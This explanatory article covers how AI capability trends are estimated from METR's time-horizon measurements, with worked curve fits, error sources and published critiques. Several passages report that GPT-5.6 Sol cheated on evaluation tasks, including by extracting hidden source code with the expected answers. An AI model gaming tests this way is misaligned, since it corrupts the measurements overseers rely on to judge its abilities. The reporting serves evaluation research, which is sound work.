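# Estimating AI capability trajectories from few and noisy early measurements

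## What is measured, and what a growth curve claims

An AI capability trajectory plots how well AI models perform against their release dates. Researchers fit a curve to these points and extend it, often by several years, to estimate when models will be able to do a kind of work they cannot do yet. The data usually cover only one or two dozen frontier models, those among the most capable when released, and every point has a wide margin of error. A forecast therefore depends on both the measurements and the kind of growth the forecaster assumed when choosing the curve.

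The best-known trajectory comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and tracks the length of the tasks those models can complete. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes that remark and disputes the chart. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can refit the curve and argue about it in detail.

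### Why the data are sparse

Only a few frontier models appear each year, and researchers can't create more for past years. METR's first series ran from 2019 to November 2025 and included 33 AI models, 17 of which were the best available at release. Those 17 provide about two and a half useful data points a year.

Measuring a single AI model is also slow. According to METR's page of current values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run each model six times on every task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and then check the runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR skips some releases, and the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a value.

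The tasks cost more than the runs. Somebody has to write each task, build an automatic way to score it, and pay skilled professionals to complete it while being timed. In a note on the limits of its method, METR calls this work "super expensive" and says that it did only as much as a sound result required. The tasks then become too easy for newer AI models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks (eight hours or more of human work) from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Two months later, METR (2026) warned that the suite was nearing saturation, since it had no task longer than 30 hours and the best AI model had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

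METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 AI models on the new January task suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed extensive changes to the software through which a model uses tools. METR's long-run trend therefore combines old values for the earliest models with new values for later ones. This matters because the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs.

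### Three kinds of capability measure

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of questions that an AI model gets right. It cannot pass 100%, so a curve of scores over time has to flatten whatever happens to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relation as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

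C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

Suppose that α is 1 and that capability rises by exactly one unit every year. Starting two units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The annual gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, and capability never slowed at all. Had it sped up, the score would have flattened sooner. (Real benchmarks often level off below 100%, because some of their answer keys are wrong, and a four-option multiple-choice test starts near 25%, where guessing gets you.)

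Inverting the formula recovers capability from the score, but the result is unreliable for scores near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% implies almost eighteen times as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. In the example, one wrongly marked question in a hundred would look like eight months of progress.

METR's time horizon avoids the fixed maximum by measuring in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with 50% probability. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success probability against task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. The measure has no upper bound in principle, because a task can take a person any length of time, but any actual suite has a longest task.

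The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person; an AI model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at how the model did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested, which is mostly self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. When METR applied the method to operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

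Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted the equation above jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but the models that took more than one benchmark make the others comparable. If several models do well on one benchmark and poorly on another, their scores determine how much harder the second is. A model that took only the harder benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as one that took only the easier.

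That scale has no natural zero or unit. The equation predicts the same scores if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we divide them all by ten and multiply every α by ten. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index uses different numbers for the same sort of quantity. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. This doesn't make Astra 1% more capable, just as 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. But distances can be compared, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, about twice the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini.

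Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used, so a claim that "AI is improving exponentially" means little unless it specifies the measure. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability on their scale, C, grew in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also compared their scale with METR's for the AI models that had both values, and found that time horizon ≈ e^(3.69·C − 4.58), in minutes, fitted fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 where 1 would be perfect. Under that formula, growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, which is exponential growth.

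### METR's values, and where its series now ends

The values below come from METR's January 2026 table. The last column gives each horizon as the number of doublings from one minute.

| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Doublings above 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 |
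| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 |

The bounds of each interval differ from the central value by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. Claude Opus 4 has a lower central value than o3 although it came out a month later, but their intervals overlap so much that their order means little. The recent values are probably a bit high. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

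After November 2025, measurements reached the limit of what the task suite can measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Above that mark, the suite can show that a model is very capable, but not reliably how much further it could go.

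When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same basic setup.

METR introduced a new suite on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite adds much longer tasks and some open-ended work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that AI models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take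 a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no intervals. The work-week figure also cannot simply be added to the table as a seventh row, because it comes from the new tasks, and the much smaller change of suite in January moved GPT-5's estimate by 55%.

### Four growth curves

Fitting a growth curve means making a claim about how the next period of time relates to the last one. The usual curves are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to two hours. In the formulas below, y is the measure of capability, t is time in years, and y₀ is the starting value of y.

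Linear growth, y = y₀ + b·t, adds the same amount b every year. On a logarithmic axis, its curve gets less steep over time because b becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

Exponential growth, y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), assumes that the relative growth rate never changes, so y multiplies by the same factor every year and doubles once in every period T. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. METR and others draw their charts this way because it is far easier to see whether a line is straight than whether a steep curve has the right steepness.

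Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking, which bends the line upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Some curves of this kind stay finite for ever, such as y = y₀ · e^(k·t + c·t²) with positive k and c. The hyperbolic family does not:

y = y₀ / (1 − t/S)^m.

As t approaches the date S, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. This happens at a finite date because each doubling in this family takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 / 0.1 = 60 months, so S is five years away. The exponent m is then about 6.6. In the plain hyperbola, where m = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. An infinite value sounds absurd for most quantities, but defenders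 of its use for time horizons argue that an AI model that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. METR regards this as a good argument.

Logistic growth assumes a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − c))).

Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential. Its relative growth rate is k·(1 − y/L), which has fallen by a tenth when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling and by half when y reaches half. That halfway point, at t = c, is the inflection point, after which the yearly gains in y start to fall. On a logarithmic axis, the curve has no inflection point. It starts nearly straight, bends gradually and levels off.

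The same S-shaped function has already come up twice. METR's method uses it to relate success to task length, and Ho and colleagues use it to relate score to capability. Neither use implies that capability itself will level off, as a logistic curve of capability over time would.

In this example, all four curves start from an AI model with a time horizon of one hour, and the first doubling takes six months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

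| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 hours | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| Exponential | 4 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Superexponential | 4.3 hours | 29 hours | about 40,000 hours |
| Logistic | 4.0 hours | 14 hours | 74 hours |

The last three differ by less than 10% after a year, far less than the margin of error for any AI model in METR's table. But after four years, the largest is more than 500 times the smallest.

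### From a slope to a doubling time

Taking the base-2 logarithm of the exponential formula gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, a straight line whose slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time T is one divided by the slope. With natural logarithms, the slope is k and the doubling time is (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k.

In METR's table, the horizon rose from 1.81 doublings above one minute for GPT-4 to 7.74 for GPT-5. That gain of 5.93 doublings in 29 months works out to roughly 4.9 months per doubling, or a little under 150 days. METR fitted a least-squares line (the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points) to all its values since 2023 and got 131 days per doubling. The same January data gave 89 days for AI models released since 2024, and 196 days for the whole period from 2019, with the old values filling in for the earliest models.

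The differences between these doubling times are larger when expressed as yearly growth. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, 131 days by 6.9, and 89 days by 17. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so two people who fit trends to the same chart from different starting years can reach very different forecasts. Press accounts tend to omit the starting year. Newsroom America describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months, whereas the trend METR reported in March 2025 for the period since 2019 was a doubling about every seven months.

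## How uncertain a single capability measurement is

Errors in time horizon estimates carry over into the doubling time calculated from them. Nobody can observe a horizon directly, so METR infers it from which tasks an AI model passes and fails. The resulting estimate is quite uncertain for any one model, and most uncertain for the newest.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

The current suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from HCAST (a collection of mostly software tasks), and five are long machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Many tasks resemble each other, so METR sorts them into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each.

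METR measures a task's length by timing skilled professionals on it and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with lengths estimated this way at 29%.

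The AI model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each run as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each AI model:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of passing it, and σ is the S-shaped function from the benchmark formula. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 2^β.

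METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising this sum over all tasks:

Σ w · (S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p)).

S is the share of runs the model passed on a task, and w is the task's weight, one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

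Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimates of both horizons for that model on the older suite, 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, so 4^(1/β) = 10.7 and β is about 0.585. On the same curve, the model has a 60% chance of success on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and a 40% chance on tasks twice as long. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.7, the 80% horizon would be 40 minutes.

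The 80% figure is mostly another reading of the same fitted curve, which has a single slope for both short and long tasks. As METR explains in its note on the method's limits, if a model gets better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time, the curve can become flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall. The Decoder therefore went too far when it concluded from the gap between the two figures that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks".

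METR calculates its margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new suite of tasks. It picks task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then does the same with the tasks in each chosen family and the runs of each chosen task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons forms the interval. For Opus 4.5 on the older suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in METR's note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

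When METR re-estimated 14 AI models on the larger task suite, the new values generally fell inside the old intervals. This is a fairly weak test of those intervals because the two suites shared many tasks.

More runs per task would not narrow the intervals much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an AI model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. A second attempt at the same task mostly repeats the first result, so more precise estimates require more tasks.

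### Few tasks in the range that matters

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much the published horizons depend on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. He considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also differ in subject and in how tidy the problem is, so the result at any given length depends on which kinds of task happen to be included.

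Shashwat Goel made this complaint in a critique that The Decoder cited when it reported the Opus 4.5 result. During 2025, the best AI models had horizons between one and four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. The suite had about six tasks in that longer range, most of them cybersecurity exercises, and one or two more successes there would have raised the model's horizon noticeably. HCAST's task descriptions are also public, so a company could collect training material for similar tasks, whether or not it wanted to improve its position on METR's chart.

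Goel also estimated horizons from each model's overall score, ignoring which tasks it had passed and assuming the same slope for every model, and still got an exponential trend. He thought this suggested that the horizon adds little to plain accuracy and that the choice of curve might be producing the trend. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied that many other curves would also give an exponential trend, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and overall scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate.

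METR has accepted part of the criticism. In a January 2026 note, it calls the shortage of tasks longer than two hours a growing problem. It also concedes that companies train their models extensively on problems a program can grade, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. METR replies that the paper was meant to estimate the rate of improvement across several orders of magnitude. Goel's objection is a strong reason not to read much into one model's horizon, but a weaker reason to doubt a slope estimated over horizons from seconds to hours. That slope still can't show whether companies have trained for this kind of task in particular.

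Barry's comparison of public and private tasks shows that a handful of tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench. When Barry left out the public tasks, most AI models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the change mainly reflects the noise in results from so few tasks.

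Measurements are most uncertain for models that can solve the hardest tasks in METR's suite. Only five tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. Its interval runs from the central estimate divided by 2.3 to the central estimate multiplied by 5.5. METR's David Rein has insisted that staff mean it literally when they call the result very noisy, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

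### The shape of the success curve

The bootstrap resamples the tasks but always fits the same kind of curve, so the published intervals leave out any error in the curve itself. METR corrected one such error in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had subtracted a penalty, β², from the quantity it maximised. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to avoid fitting noise, but this one made every success curve slightly too flat.

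The effect of flattening the fitted curve depended on how capable the AI model was. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. The same flattening tended to make the estimate too short for a weak model, because most tasks are longer than its horizon.

Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Suppose the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a task and the model fails one run in ten. The failure subtracts 6.9 from the sum that METR maximises, because ln 0.001 is −6.9. If the curve had predicted 90%, the failure would have subtracted only 2.3, and the nine successes together about 0.9. The best fit therefore lowers its predictions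 for easy tasks, which requires a flatter curve or a shorter horizon. A shorter horizon would fit the results on long tasks worse, so the curve flattens. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours, and so no results to count against a flatter curve that stays high for longer and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Barry tested this by changing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The curve fitted to the altered record is steeper and crosses the original curve at a task length of between five and six hours, so it predicts more success on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones. Only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon in this test, probably because its horizon was closest to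 the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of estimating success from task length. Some kept the logistic curve but capped success at 99.5%, or gave all AI models the same slope. Others used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5 across methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Across recent AI models, the alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

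Barry fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out, then scored its predictions for that family. The logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, apparently because separate slopes add more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's own, came close, so the data don't clearly favor one. The 80% horizon is even more disputed. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% values are roughly ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

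### Uncertain human times

The curve also treats each task's length as exact. Barry estimated from repeated attempts that one person's time falls within a factor of about three of a task's true length in 80% of cases, and that a researcher's estimate falls within a factor of four equally often. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose recorded times are too long, so METR probably overstates the length of its longest tasks and therefore the 50% horizons of the AI models that pass them.

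A crude remedy is to count every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Barry's other method was SIMEX (short for simulate and extrapolate). He added random error to the human times, refitted the horizons on 200 altered data sets at each level of added error, and recorded how the average horizon grew. He then extrapolated that relation back to estimate the horizon with the original error removed.

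For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the horizon by 36%, but that figure could easily be wrong. When he added as much error as he thinks the data already contain, 95% of the results lay between no change and an increase of 150%. For METR's current type of curve, he thinks the likely reduction is 25–40%, but he can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The table shows how combining this correction with the exclusion of public tasks changes the model's 50% horizon.

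| Human times | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |

The lowest of the four values is almost exactly the lower bound of METR's published interval. Barry warns against relying on the corrected figures, but most of his choices lower the estimate, which suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low.

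METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect, shortening the estimated horizons. If a professional gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), included them and found horizons 28–47% longer. That would offset much or all of the SIMEX reduction, though the two changes can't simply be multiplied because they come from different analyses. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The analyst has published the code and discloses that AI wrote practically all of it.

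### Why tenfold jumps are not equally hard

Even with perfect human times, METR's curve assumes something about difficulty. It treats every doubling of task length as the same added difficulty for an AI model, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. In the simpler of their two statistical models,

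ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t),

where α is an AI model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend wherever the data required as long as it never turned downwards. All the AI models share one f, so together they provide enough results to estimate its shape.

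The second version draws on item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what the task's length would predict, and allows a whole family of tasks to be unusually hard or easy. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

The fitted f rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For these AI models, a half-hour task in the suite was hardly harder than a two-minute one, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. GPT-4, which METR estimates at 3.5 minutes, is in the flat part. The flat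 part also affects what counts as acceleration on such a chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility improved predictions by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three weightings of the tasks, for a total of 12 measures. Both of their versions had better average scores on all 12 than the logistic curve with a common slope, which had scored better than METR's standard curve on 11.

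Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For six of these, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, there is too little evidence to tell which method predicts better. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the paper provides little evidence on whether Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours or 7.

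Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores, α, and found that they matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizon estimates matched METR's less closely. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on this suite, even where their values in minutes are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. Neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate a horizon, so the pattern appears only when the horizons are plotted against release date. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing across tasks. They cannot know the shape of f beyond 30 hours, where it could flatten again or become much steeper.

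### Errors that shift the curve and errors that bend it

All AI models in the series face largely the same tasks, with the same human times. If METR's professionals are slower than the engineers at a leading AI company, the human times, and therefore the horizons, are all too long by roughly the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, such an error moves the whole curve up by the same distance, which changes when the curve reaches a given level but doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling.

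Because of these shared errors, METR can compare two AI models more precisely than it can measure either one. It calculates each model's interval separately, so the overlap between two intervals overstates the uncertainty about which model is better. METR still thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

An error specific to one AI model bends the curve because it moves only that model's point. Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench may be an example. Cheating can produce a far larger error. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, and METR considers neither reliable. METR adds in its own summary that the test prompts can also affect how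 often a model cheats, so the size of this problem depends partly on the set-up.

Errors with a shared cause can also change the shape of the curve when they affect AI models unequally. The regularization mistake inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to shrink those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly too fast. Noise in the human times had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a systematic mistake in researchers' estimates of how long those tasks take people would mainly affect the latest models.

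How much this matters depends on the period. METR argues that an error that grows with task length can't change the long-run doubling time much, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. That range is a little over 13 doublings, so an error that built up to a factor of two across it would put the trend off by one doubling in 13, or about 8%. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by only 2.4 doublings, and a factor-of-two error in the last value would be about 40% of that growth.

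ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR on the longer trend, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It didn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, because the necessary data aren't public. If so, they would have finished those tasks faster than the other professionals would have, METR would understate the length of the longest tasks, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

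### Only record-setters reach the trend line

Choosing which AI models to include introduces another error, even if METR measures each one without bias. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits the trend only to models whose horizon is higher than that of any earlier model. This is sensible because the trend is supposed to describe the frontier, and a small, cheap model released in the same month would obscure it. But METR applies the rule to measured horizons, so a model can set a record by being better or by being lucky with the tasks.

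If three AI models have the same true horizon, and each is measured with a 95% interval that extends by a factor of two either way, the highest measurement, which becomes the record, will be about 35% too high on average. Only errors specific to each model contribute to this excess, because shared errors raise or lower all three measurements together and don't affect which is highest. If these model-specific errors are half as large, the average excess is about 16%.

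Recent records are probably inflated more than old ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The first AI model in a series is included whatever its score, so luck plays no part in its selection. Later models have more rivals, and they are closer to the end of the suite, where measurements are noisier. If every record were too high by the same percentage, the trend line would only shift upwards.

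A record set by luck can also keep later AI models off the trend line. Claude Opus 4, for instance, is left off because o3 had a slightly higher measurement a month earlier. The bias is greatest when several companies release models of similar ability within a few months, and smaller when a model is several times better than its predecessors, because that model would set a record with or without luck.

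## Fitting a growth curve to a handful of AI models

To fit a curve, researchers choose the parameters that bring it as close as possible to the measured values, usually by least squares. Each AI model has a residual, its measured value minus the value on the curve, and least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring stops misses above and below the curve from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

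For a straight line, y = a + b·x, a formula gives the answer directly:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² and a = ȳ − b·x̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y.

### A line through six points

For the six AI models in METR's table, let x be the number of days since GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023, and let y be the time horizon in doublings above one minute. The averages are 690 days and 6.23 doublings. GPT-4 came out 690 days before the average date, and its horizon is 4.42 doublings below the average. It therefore adds about 3,049 to the top of the fraction for the slope and 690², or 476,100, to the bottom. Summed over all six models, the top is 4,044 and the bottom is 616,790.

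The slope b is then 0.00656 doublings a day, or 2.4 a year. The doubling time, 1/b, is about 152 days. The table compares the line with the measurements.

| AI model | Days since GPT-4 | Doublings, measured | Doublings, on the line | Residual | Minutes, measured | Minutes, on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.70 | +0.11 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 5.91 | 6.38 | −0.47 | 60 | 83 |
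| o3 | 764 | 6.92 | 6.71 | +0.21 | 121 | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 800 | 6.66 | 6.95 | −0.29 | 101 | 123 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 7.74 | 7.45 | +0.29 | 214 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 8.32 | 8.17 | +0.16 | 320 | 287 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set of AI models and estimates a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The six-point result falls within that interval.

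### METR's original fit

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each model's time horizon on its announcement date, using 13 AI models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest versions still available and kept the original dates. GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to work with METR's tool-using software, so they entered a zero for it on every longer task. Leaving those zeros out made almost no difference.

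The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. A revised version of the paper, which adds o3, gives 207 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench, and found a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. Only two of the nine dated from 2023. METR then wrote 66 very short tasks, which take a person between one and 30 seconds, so that it could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This extended the series four years further back, which is most of its length.

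Kwa and colleagues also fitted a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. They considered more flexible curves too, including a logistic curve and a double exponential,

ln(horizon) = a + b · e^(c·(t + d)),

which looks like ordinary exponential growth when c is small. They decided against these because they had only 12 frontier models (by the revised version's count), and an exponential with two parameters already fitted very well. More parameters, they thought, would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. METR still cites the comparison with the linear and hyperbolic curves as a reason for drawing an exponential trend, although it covers only AI models released up to March 2025.

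### Why a high R² proves little

Kwa and colleagues judged the fit by R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

Their fits had an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. The six-point line has a slightly higher R² of 0.983, because its squared residuals add up to 0.47 and the squared distances from the average add up to 26.98. But the second sum is large because horizons rose a great deal, and GPT-4's distance from the average makes up 72% of it. So almost any curve that climbs from GPT-4 to the models of 2025 will have a high R².

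Points from a different kind of curve can give an even higher R². In the superexponential example from the table of four growth curves, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A straight line through the logarithms of the starting value and the next five doublings has an R² of 0.994. For the logistic example, which has a ceiling of 100 hours, values taken every six months for three years give an R² of 0.996, even though the curve has reached 41 hours by then and is visibly bending on a logarithmic chart.

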